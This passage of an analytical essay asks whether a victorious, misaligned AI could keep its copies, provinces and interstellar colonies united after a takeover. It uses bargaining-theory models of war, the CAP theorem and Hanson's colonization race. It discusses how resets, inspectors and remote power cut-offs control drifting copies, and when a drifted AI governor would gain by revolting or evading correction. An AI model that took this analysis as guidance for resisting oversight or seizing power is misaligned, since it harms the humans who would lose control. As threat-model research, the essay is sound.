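The table assumes that the copies make their errors independently, given the chance in the first column. In the second row, a shared bias makes every copy more likely to choose the wrong answer than the right one. Adding voters then makes the vote less likely to reach the right answer by luck.

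Giving copies different briefings can help if the bias comes from the briefing. For example, if hearing the case for rebellion first makes a copy more likely to accept it, copies that all hear the arguments in that order will be biased in the same direction. Varying the order makes their errors more like random drift, which a vote can correct. Different briefings won't remove a bias that was already in the saved state.

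### Halting inquiry

The centre could also try to prevent drift by keeping its copies away from whatever causes it. If an argument repeatedly caused conflict between copies, weak AI systems could learn to recognise and block it. The centre would then settle the question with an option that was not the best but was certain to avoid catastrophe. *AGI and Lock-in* also considers an institution that stops all philosophy that might change its values, or even all technological progress. Technology alone is unlikely to change values, according to the paper, so a cautious victor might ban philosophy first and let technological work continue.

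Resets would be much easier if the world stopped changing completely. The saved state would never go out of date, so fresh copies could start work with almost nothing to relearn. They would also encounter few new ideas that could make them drift.

This would make the victor worse at achieving its own goal. If it wants as many factories as possible and bans research into microscopic machines, its copies will never quarrel over whether those machines count as factories. But it may give up a billion factories that it would have wanted if it had understood them.

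Disagreements that arise from philosophical inquiry may not divide an AI-run order permanently. *AGI and Lock-in* raises the possibility that all institutions that pursue philosophy far enough would come to behave in much the same way, for example if there are moral truths to discover. Parts of the order that reasoned separately might then disagree for a while but eventually agree, though perhaps on a different goal from the one they started with.

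## How distance limits control

Resets, merges and a common judge all depend on messages between the centre and its copies, and no message travels faster than light. People on opposite sides of the Earth can talk with barely any lag, but a faster mind would do much more thinking while it waited for a reply. *AGI and Lock-in* points out that transistors can send signals orders of magnitude faster than human neurons. If an AI system ran 1,000 times as fast as a human mind, it could do about six weeks of human thinking in an hour.

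| Distance | One-way delay | Equivalent wait for a mind 1,000 times faster than a human |
|---|---|---|
| To the far side of the Earth, by cable | 0.1 seconds | Under 2 minutes |
| To the Moon | 1.3 seconds | 21 minutes |
| To Mars at its farthest | 22 minutes | 15 days |
| To the nearest star | A little over 4 years | Over 4,000 years |
| Across the galaxy | 100,000 years | 100 million years |

A question and its answer take twice as long as a one-way message. Running at 1,000 times human speed is only an illustration, and a victorious AI could choose to run its minds more slowly. At a thousandth of human speed, a message to the nearest star would take about a day and a half of the system's own time. But if one colony broke this speed limit and ran at 1,000 times human speed, it would have a million times as much thinking time as the others.

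### Delay within an order on Earth

A governor in Virginia could get a ruling from a centre on the other side of the Earth in 0.2 seconds, which it would experience as a little over three minutes. Few decisions outside combat are too urgent to wait that long. Provinces could therefore share one interpreter of the victor's goal and exchange information constantly.

Physical force travels much more slowly than signals. If the centre sent machines to retake a power station and the flight took 12 hours, a governor that thinks 1,000 times faster than a human would have the equivalent of 500 days to prepare. The centre would do better to install switches that let it cut the governor's power remotely. Delay helps a faction that already exists, but it doesn't give a governor a reason to revolt, so it is a minor cause of division in an order confined to Earth.

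An AI governing Mars would wait up to a month, as it experiences time, for an answer, a delay many human rulers lived with. Beyond the solar system, the waits would be longer than any human government has lasted.

### The choice between waiting and acting

Banks have the same problem on a small scale. Suppose two data centres in different cities both store the balance of an account that holds $100, and the link between them fails. Someone then tries to withdraw $100 in each city. If both data centres approve the withdrawals, their records no longer agree and the bank has lost $100. If they wait for the link to return, the customer gets no money until then.

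According to the *CAP theorem*, which the computer scientist Eric Brewer put forward in 2000, a system whose parts are out of contact can guarantee consistency (the parts agree on the shared records) or availability (the parts can respond), but not both. *A Critique of the CAP Theorem* (2015) notes that a system that has to behave like a single copy may need to delay its work until contact returns.

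Lee, Bateni and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying and Generalizing the CAP Theorem*, treat a broken link as the extreme case of a slow one. They prove that if the delay grows without limit, either the disagreement between the parts or the time they spend waiting must grow without limit too. For example, a colony four light-years away can act at once if it accepts four-year-old information about Earth, but it must wait three years if it needs to know everything that happened there up to a year before a question arose.

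Delays can also cause misunderstandings when messages arrive in the wrong order. In an example that Lee and colleagues adapt, Sally posts that her son is missing, then that someone has found him, and Joe replies that this is good news. Anyone who receives Joe's reply before Sally's second message will think Joe is glad the boy is missing. A colony could misread a loyal neighbour's messages in the same way.

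Colonies can safely make some decisions separately. If two colonies each build factories, they can add up their totals later, and the order of construction doesn't matter. But if both claim the star between them, one has to give up its claim. A victor could let its colonies make the first kind of decision freely and agree with them on rules for the second kind before they leave.

### An emergency at the nearest star

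Suppose the victor tells a colony at the nearest star to leave one planet untouched for later use. Years later, flares from the star begin to destroy the colony's chip factories, and only material from that planet can shield them. An answer from Earth would take more than eight years, or over 8,000 years as the colony experiences time. The colony may not survive the wait, but if it dismantles the planet without permission, the victor will keep planning to use it until the news reaches Earth.

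A loyal colony could make either choice. The CAP theorem concerns shared records, so it doesn't imply that the colony's goals will change. But the colony will have to decide what the victor's goal requires in thousands of new cases before anyone can correct it, and it may treat each decision as a precedent for the next. *AGI and Lock-in* accepts that the speed of light limits how far an order can rely on a central interpreter. It also warns that AI systems that maintain their values separately are more likely to end up with slightly different ones and perhaps come into conflict.

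Distance also creates two of the four conditions for a war inside the order. A colony needs its own power, factories and defences to survive, so it has independent means. The centre can't detect and correct a change in the colony's goals in time. Peace then depends on whether the colony's aims diverge from the centre's and, if so, whether fighting looks better than a settlement.

### The race to the frontier

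*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models what happens if colonists' aims vary. In the model, colonists send out "seeds", which land at stars or other "oases", grow into colonies and launch more seeds. Nobody can enforce a claim to an unsettled star, so the first seed to arrive gets it.

Suppose a colony launches N seeds and, on average, one in every A survives to found a new colony. Each colony then founds N/A others. At the very front of the expansion, Hanson argues, N/A must equal 1. If it were higher, some colonies could launch their seeds a little earlier, still replace themselves, and pull ahead. Their descendants would become the new front. If x is the distance between one generation of colonies and the next, and T is the time between them, the front moves at

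the highest possible x/T for which N/A ≥ 1

Small differences in behaviour decide which colonies lead the expansion. Suppose one line of colonies advances 10 light-years every 100 years, while another spends an extra year at each star building factories for the victorious AI. After a million years, the second line is about 1,000 light-years behind, and the first has already claimed the best stars.

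Colonists who stop racing outward to new stars may still control most of the settled space. Hanson (2008), in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, assumes that even a moderately developed colony can defend itself with far fewer resources than an invader would need. If so, whoever stays at a star early can keep it, and he expects the aims of those who stay to be somewhat arbitrary. A victor that wanted factories might find most of its stars controlled by colonies that wanted something else.

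Hanson gives at least a 5 percent chance that his assumptions will apply well to at least 5 percent of our descendants. He also describes an alternative in which a strong central government keeps nearly all colonists alike for a million years, and every colonist works to stop its neighbours, descendants and future selves from changing. A victorious AI would presumably try to impose the same uniformity.

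The centre would have its best chance of enforcing such a policy early on, while the home system is still growing and inventing and can overrun disobedient colonies with richer, more advanced expeditions. Once technology stops improving, a fleet sent from behind has no advantage that would let it catch the front, and a distant target can dodge long-range weapons by moving unpredictably.

### The case for loyal colonies

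*AGI and Lock-in* argues that an order could keep its values even if its colonies were too far apart to communicate, because enough error correction can overcome the great distances and times involved. It cites a similar point Shulman made in 2012. If every expedition starts with stable values, each colony can keep them on its own. Colonies that later meet may have developed different methods, but they can settle such differences by rules that the order fixed in advance and preserved perfectly. For example, a rule could give a disputed star to whichever expedition set out first.

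A colony that kept the victor's goal need not lose Hanson's race either. It could spread as fast as possible while there were stars left to claim, then turn to building factories. The race would eventually end because the expansion of the universe puts all but a finite number of galaxies out of reach.

But a colony that came to want every star for itself could ignore the rules fixed in advance, so the argument depends on its assumption that each expedition has stable values. The journey need not threaten those values, because the centre could send a probe with its main AI system switched off, so that the system learned nothing on the way. The system would start learning after landing, though, and error correction doesn't stop drift that comes from learning. A colony could carry its own inspectors and a saved state for resets, but the inspectors would be exposed to much the same events as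 the systems they checked. If all of them drifted together, nobody nearby would notice.

Hanson assumes that colonists' values differ or change enough for selection to work, but doesn't show that an AI's values would. He adds in a later chapter that personalities must also be fairly stable from one generation to the next, since selection can't favour a habit that descendants don't inherit. Accurate copying could therefore hinder selection or help it. If every expedition came from one tested state, there would be little variation to select from. But if several provinces had already drifted apart and each launched its own expeditions, error correction would preserve their differences, and the fastest would lead the expansion.

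The number of generations matters too. *Space races* notes that settlement distances in Hanson's model are small, so evolution has many generations to act on, whereas long-range settlement involves few. *Relativistic Colonization* describes a long-range plan by the researchers Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg in which one solar system sends a probe directly to every reachable galaxy. Each probe then copies itself and sends probes to every star in its galaxy.

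The goal would pass through only two handovers in that plan, compared with 10,000 for a line of colonies crossing our galaxy in hops of 10 light-years. If each handover had a one in 1,000 chance of changing the goal, the goal would survive 99.8 percent of the time with two handovers and about 0.005 percent of the time with 10,000. Hanson assumes no seed can reliably and quickly travel a million light-years in a single voyage. The two sides therefore disagree partly about engineering that nobody can test yet.

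### What it would cost to keep colonies united

A victor could stop research in its colonies too, and have each one guard its star with a fixed program. That would limit drift, but a colony might not survive an emergency its designers hadn't foreseen. It could also face a neighbour that had kept learning. Being able to defend itself with few resources would help a colony against an invasion, though Hanson thinks weapons that simply destroy a distant colony might not take too many resources to use.

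Another option is to settle only a few nearby stars. *AGI and Lock-in* notes that this would be enough for an order that only wanted to survive the end of the Earth, and that its parts could still communicate with delays of a few years. But a victor that wants as many factories as possible would be giving up nearly all of the galaxy, since only about a dozen of its at least 100 billion stars lie within ten light-years. A fast mind would also experience a delay of a few years as thousands of years, so even these colonies would have to govern themselves.

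The strictest policy is to ban anyone from leaving. *A Brief Chat on World Government* argues that people should not settle Mars or other planets until a world government can manage the colonies, because the speed of light would otherwise divide humanity into competing factions forever. It concedes that only a world government could enforce the delay. A victorious AI would have that power. One commenter replies that a single AI could correct its own errors because there would be "exactly one version of it", but this would stop being true once the AI had colonies that received its updates four years late.

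A ban also has to work every time. *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, a post on Hanson's blog, warns that one lasting escape could undo every other success, and that the risk grows as colonies multiply and spread. If 5,000 colonies each had a one in 1,000 chance of ever breaking the rules, the chance that all would comply is under 1 percent. A ban is much easier to enforce while every launch site is on Earth. The post adds that a civilization that stayed home would be at a great disadvantage if it ever met an expanding alien one, perhaps in a billion years.

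People disagree about whether human settlement of space would have similar costs. The philosopher Émile Torres argues in Nautilus that colonizing space could make human annihilation more likely. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* calls Torres's picture of conflict largely flawed and warns that such arguments could delay or prevent a flourishing future. A victorious AI that cared only about factories would face the same trade-off between safety and growth, but its colonists could all start with the same aims.

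The centre of an interstellar order could not overrule a colony in time to matter, so the order could not be united in the way that one on Earth can. At best it would consist of many self-governing colonies that happened to want the same thing. This could last if they all came from one well-tested version of the AI, passed through few generations and had no reason to race one another. If they spread in many short hops and kept learning separately, some would probably develop their own aims, and the centre would hear about it years after they had acted.

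## When divided parts would fight, bargain or merge

A province or colony whose aims have changed can keep obeying, fight, or negotiate. Its choice depends largely on how much it already gets of what it wants under the centre's rule, how much more it could get by winning a fight, and how likely it is to win.

### When a revolt pays

Suppose the governor of Virginia has drifted. On the governor's own scale, complete victory over the centre is worth 1 and defeat is worth 0. Obedience is worth v, the share of victory's value that the governor gets by staying loyal. If a revolt would succeed with probability p, its expected value is

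p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

Revolt is therefore worthwhile only if p is greater than v. With v = 0.95, the governor needs more than a 95 percent chance of winning. If the fighting would also destroy a tenth of what the winner gains, even a certain victory would be worth only 0.9, and the governor should obey whatever the odds. With v = 0.1 and the same destruction, a one-in-eight chance is enough.

To prevent revolts, the centre can lower p, for example by keeping weapons away from governors, or raise v by giving them more of what they want. Some safety measures lower v instead. For example, a governor whose goals have drifted and that expects a reset next month gains almost nothing by obeying, so even a very risky revolt may look worthwhile.

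The assumption that defeat is worth nothing fits a governor that cares about its own survival or its own province, but not one that cares only about the state of the world. If the second kind revolts and loses, the centre goes on building roughly the same world as before, so a copy that doesn't mind being deleted can be harder to deter than a selfish one. For example, if victory is worth 1 to such a governor, obedience 0.95 and a failed revolt 0.90, it does better on average by revolting whenever its chance of winning is above 50%.

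### How a small difference in goals can matter a great deal

Copies whose goals differ only slightly may not have a v close to 1 if they want as much as possible of something. Suppose the centre and Virginia both want as many factories as possible and disagree only about whether microscopic machines count. The centre, which counts them, will turn everything it can into such machines because they take the fewest resources to make. Virginia, which counts only steelworks and the like, will get almost nothing it wants.

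Assadi makes the related point in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that the best possible future could easily have many times the moral value of a merely good one. An AI system could likewise value a world the centre considered excellent at a tenth of the system's own ideal.

Goals that are easy to satisfy make revolt less attractive. If the value a governor gets from resources grows with their square root, a quarter of all resources is worth half as much to it as the whole. If the value grows in direct proportion, a quarter is worth only a quarter as much. Assadi describes the researcher Ben Garfinkel's argument that people become satiated quickly enough for conflict to lose its appeal as they grow richer. Assadi adds that this depends on a fact about present human psychology that could change. An AI that wants as many factories as possible never becomes satiated.

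### Why both sides should prefer a deal

If Virginia has a good chance of winning, the centre could offer it a larger share instead of fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why states so often fail to make such deals when both sides know that war will destroy lives and resources.

Suppose the centre would win a war with a probability of 60 percent, and the fighting would cost each side the equivalent of 10 percent of the prize. War is then worth 60 − 10 = 50 percent of the prize to the centre and 40 − 10 = 30 percent to Virginia. Any division that gives the centre between 50 and 70 percent is better than war for both. In general, if p is the first side's chance of winning and the two sides' costs are c₁ and c₂, the bargaining range for the first side's share runs from

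p − c₁ to p + c₂

This range could be very narrow in a war between AI factions, because its width depends on how large the losses from fighting are relative to the prize. If the prize is everything the order could build over millions of years, each side might lose only 0.1 percent of it in a short war. The range would then run from 59.9 to 60.1 percent, and a small misjudgment could make both sides miss it.

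Copies might also tolerate enormous losses. Shulman imagines a surprise attack that destroys the enemy but provokes retaliation that kills 90 percent of the attacker's population. This would be a disaster for individuals who care about their own survival, but copies that accept deletion could treat it as routine, since they could replace the dead from saved states once they had new hardware.

Fearon assumes that neither side prefers a gamble to a safe share of the same average size. A side with a goal such as owning every star could prefer the gamble. Suppose each side values a share of the prize by its square, so that half is worth only a quarter as much as all of it. The centre would then need about 71 percent of the prize to match what it expects from war, and Virginia would need about 55 percent. No division can give both enough, though they could still draw lots for the whole prize.

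### Private information and bluffing

Fearon gives two main reasons why rational sides miss a deal that both would prefer. One is that each side knows things about its own strength or determination that the other doesn't, and has an incentive to misrepresent them. If the centre believes it has an 80 percent chance of winning, it will demand at least 70 percent of the prize. If Virginia believes its own chance is 60 percent, it will demand at least 50 percent, bringing the total demanded to at least 120 percent.

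Fearon illustrates this with the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win and refused to compromise. Japan's chief of staff gave Japan a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about both armies, but Russia had no reason to believe Japan's claims about the quality of its own forces, and explaining the plan of attack would have made it less likely to work.

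Former copies would have some advantages over Russia and Japan. They started with the same way of reasoning, so if they shared all their evidence, they should reach similar estimates. Each could also run a copy from a saved state they have in common and study how it bargains. But that copy would have no information about weapons the other side had built since the split. A common origin could even make matters worse. If both sides had inherited a tendency to overrate surprise attacks, both would be too confident.

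Inspections could correct false estimates, but they might also show an enemy where to strike. In Assadi's example, the United States would struggle to prove that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack without making that retaliation easier to prevent. He suggests that zero-knowledge proofs, which establish a claim without revealing anything else, might one day help. Virginia could perhaps use one to prove that its declared missiles met a certain standard, but it would still need another way to show that it had declared all of them.

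A side may also fight to build a reputation. Fearon notes that small groups sometimes fight wars they expect to lose so that others will see them as hard to subdue. A centre with a thousand provinces would have a similar incentive. If it gave Virginia a larger share, the other 999 governors would learn that they could gain by threatening to revolt, so the centre might fight even if it would lose more in the war than Virginia was worth.

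### Promises that nobody can enforce

Two sides can agree about their strength and still fight because neither can trust the other to keep a deal. Fearon's other main reason for fighting is this commitment problem. He compares it to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than have a shoot-out, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can make a believable promise not to. The prospect of future dealings doesn't help, because whoever wrongly trusts the other may be killed first.

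Large advantages from striking first create this problem. Suppose the centre would win 75 percent of the time if it attacked first, but only 45 percent if Virginia did. If each side's losses from war equal 10 percent of the prize, the centre needs at least 65 percent of the prize to resist attacking, and Virginia needs at least 45. These add up to 110 percent, so no peaceful division is stable. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages are often this large between states, and thinks they more often add to other causes of war by narrowing the range of divisions both sides would accept. They could be larger between copies, which might have the same security flaws. Each copy would then know an attack that worked on the other, and whichever used it first could win.

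A shift in power has a similar effect. Suppose the centre's chance of winning will rise from 60 to 90 percent next year, when it finishes new weapons factories. War now is worth 30 percent to Virginia, but war next year would be worth nothing, so the centre could then demand everything. The centre would gladly promise Virginia 30 percent for good, but nothing would stop it from breaking the promise next year. Even giving Virginia everything this year wouldn't make up for all the years afterwards. Virginia would therefore fight now to avoid having to accept a worse peace later.

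Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies Fearon's model to a war between AI and people. Goldstein expects shifts in power to be a serious problem because AI abilities can rise suddenly. AI factions could face the same problem if one of them built a much better successor. Such shifts would be less common once the AIs had invented nearly everything.

Concessions can shift power too. Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few tiny islands in 1939, partly because it expected Stalin to use them to press for more, and the two countries went to war. Assadi describes the same difficulty. If a country with a 60 percent chance of victory gets control of 60 percent of the disputed resources, it may then be strong enough to make new demands. A faction that rejoined the centre would have to give up its reactors and weapons, and would need a very good reason to believe that the centre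 wouldn't then rewrite the faction's weights.

### Stakes that can't be divided

Former copies might fight over prizes that seem impossible to share. Two might both want to be the centre, or each might want its own definition of a factory to be official. Fearon finds this explanation for fighting less convincing than the others, because the two sides could usually trade something else, take turns or draw lots. Mafia bosses have apparently avoided wars by allocating construction contracts by lottery.

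The centre and Virginia could therefore hold a draw that gave the centre a 60 percent chance of winning everything. Each would have the same odds as in a war but avoid the cost. However, if Virginia won the draw, the centre could fight anyway and win 60 percent of the time. Its total chance of winning everything would then be 60 + 0.4 × 60 = 84 percent. Virginia would foresee this and refuse to take part. Powell (2006) therefore argues that indivisible stakes are a commitment problem, not a separate cause of war.

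### Merging into one agent

If the two sides merged, they would no longer have to keep promises to each other. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compares AI systems with companies that want to cooperate. Companies that trade have to bargain, enforce contracts and do without information that the other side keeps private. A merger avoids some of these problems but makes it harder to get everyone in the larger company to serve its aims. Dai suggests that merging might be much more attractive to AI systems than to companies, because AI systems could build a new AI to pursue a combination of their goals. In *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, he expects this ability to let AI systems coordinate more easily and on a larger scale than people can.

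This differs from averaging the weights of two copies, which might have unpredictable effects on their goals. Here the sides would choose the new goal deliberately, for example

merged goal = w × (centre's goal) + (1 − w) × (Virginia's goal)

The centre, being stronger, might ask for w = 0.6, but this formula doesn't guarantee Virginia 40 percent of anything. Suppose a tonne of steel adds one point to the centre's score if it becomes microscopic machines, or one point to Virginia's if it becomes part of a steelworks. The first use adds 0.6 to the merged score and the second adds 0.4, so the new AI would turn every tonne into microscopic machines. Virginia would have done better by fighting, so before merging it would have to insist on a guaranteed share of the steel, or on a formula that gave each goal less credit for each extra tonne.

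The sides could merge in steps. They would agree on a design, build the new AI at a site both could watch, hand over their resources a little at a time, and then shut themselves down. Small transfers would limit what either side could lose early on. At some point, though, the new AI would become too strong for them to stop, and by then both would need to be sure of its goal.

That is a serious obstacle for the former parts of a misaligned victor. If they diverged because the victor couldn't reliably give other AI systems its goal, they may be no better at giving the new merged system a compromise goal. They can't avoid this problem by copying, because no existing system has that goal.

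### Treaties with joint inspectors

Two sides give up less in a treaty than in a merger, because each keeps its own goal. Assadi discusses "treaty bots", robots that rivals would build together to enforce an agreement. The rivals would have to trust that neither had sabotaged the design. Assadi cites a 2015 programming contest in which competitors wrote software to verify nuclear disarmament, with a trick hidden in code that looked legitimate. The winning program could wrongly identify an object with very little nuclear material as a weapon, so a country could get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept.

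Shulman's proposal relies on joint teams of inspectors instead of a single device. Each team would include copies from every side and run inside a program that protected them from tampering and whose code anyone could read. Every inspector would see the same sensor data and have its own way to alert the world. Their messages would be short and public, making it hard to hide codes in them. Regular resets would protect each side's secrets. Shulman thinks such arrangements could grow until several groups of copies formed a singleton, if they did so before spreading through space made that impossible.

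Even joint teams can't rule out forces hidden where they never look. How much a hidden force matters depends on the deal. If the centre gets 60 percent and Virginia 40, each gets 10 percent more than it expects from war. A hidden force that raised Virginia's chance of winning by five percentage points would not make war worthwhile for it. But if both sides had destroyed all their declared weapons, a thousand hidden drones might be enough to win. A treaty that leaves both sides armed can therefore be safer than one that disarms them completely.

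Power may also shift before a treaty takes effect, for example if inspections take a month to set up and a stronger successor takes a week to build. The sides could agree to stop building successors while they negotiate, but they would have no inspectors yet to check that they had stopped.

Assadi doubts that AI systems will coordinate almost perfectly. If they resemble today's neural networks, their code may be no easier for them to understand or modify than human brains are for people. He also thinks it is too early to be confident that future technology will favour transparency over deception.

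### Whether the wars would ever end

If the parts fight and one wins, the winner is again a single power with many copies and subagents, and whatever divided the first order could divide the new one. Suppose each new order has a 20 percent chance of never splitting. The chance that ten orders in a row split is then about 11 percent, so a lasting order would probably emerge after several wars. If each war also had a 5 percent chance of destroying everyone who could rebuild, a lasting order would emerge about 83 percent of the time. If Tivy is right that no such order can last, the wars would never produce a lasting one.

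Later regimes might be more stable than earlier ones, because each winner could study why the previous regime split. But the faction that wins a war is the one best at fighting, and it may not be the best at staying united.

Division could instead become permanent if defence were much easier than attack. Suppose either side would win only 20 percent of the time if it attacked first, and the war would use up resources worth 10 percent of the prize to it, win or lose. Attacking would then gain it 10 percent of the prize on average, so any division that gave both sides more than that would be stable. Star systems may be easy to defend, as Hanson assumes, so distance could make an AI order more likely to divide but less likely to fight over the division.

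Assadi's main argument is about how prolonged competition shapes the future. He describes an "evolutionary future" as one where competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. His historical example is farming. Early farmers were less healthy than hunter-gatherers, but farming could feed more people on the same land, so farmers tended to win fights over territory. Most of the world ended up farming, although no one had chosen this for humanity.

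He identifies three conditions that could prevent such a future: a world government, strong coordination among separate powers, or a strong advantage for defence. If all three are absent, he finds it hard to see how anyone could avoid that future. If it would then be unavoidable, its minimum probability is the product of the chances that each condition is absent, given that the previous ones are. Illustrative chances of 50, 60 and 50 percent give a minimum of 15 percent.

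Assadi writes about humanity's ability to choose its future, but the same conditions apply to a divided AI order. A victorious AI starts with a world government. If it splits, its parts have to rely on treaties, a merger or strong defences to keep competition from determining what happens next. Reunification might come too late, because competition can change what the competitors value. A province that uses its steel for weapons and copies of itself may defeat one that uses it for the factories the victor wanted. The final winner could then build a permanent order that did not serve the victor's original goal.

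Even a very long period of unity might not prevent this. Assadi points out that a world government that broke up after a million years would have ruled for only a tiny fraction of the time that Earth can still support life.

### What it would mean for surviving humans

Humans who survived the takeover would have little to bargain with. Goldstein says strategic models of conflict stop applying when one side is vastly stronger, as when a person steps on an anthill. Their continued survival would depend on whether some faction cared about them or found them useful.

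| What happens to the AI order | Main danger for humans | What might help them |
|---|---|---|
| It splits once, then settles by agreement | The factions agree on a future that has no place for people | There is little or no fighting, and a faction that cares about people can bargain for them |
| It splits and fights repeatedly | Each war could kill the remaining humans | A faction may need human help or leave some regions alone |
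| It stays divided for good | Rivals may use the land and energy that people need | No single power can remove people everywhere |

*The Polarity Problem* suggests that several AI powers would likely be safer for humanity than one. This is more plausible if people still have armies and industries when those powers emerge. After a takeover, humans might still matter to two evenly matched factions, for example if they controlled a mine that both needed. But the factions could also agree to split the humans' resources, as European powers did when they divided up Africa.

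Repeated wars would be especially dangerous for people, who need clean air, food and a narrow range of temperatures. Copies can restart from saved states, so a war they considered minor could easily kill every human. If each war had a 10 percent chance of killing all remaining humans, their chance of surviving seven wars would be about 48 percent.

A peaceful settlement might not protect people either. Hanson once argued that people could live comfortably on their property even after they stopped running the world, if robots kept peace with humans under the same laws they used among themselves. Dai replies in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* that AI systems able to merge their goals would not need such laws. If an AI had already conquered the world, human property rights would probably have disappeared before its factions began to negotiate.

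People would do better if at least one faction with real power cared about them. Keeping a small human population alive would take very little of a planet's resources, so the other factions might agree to it in return for a minor concession. Yet the factions most likely to protect people could also find it hardest to merge. Dai argues that an AI designed to let humans shut it down or change it seemingly couldn't merge with one that didn't allow this without giving up that safeguard.
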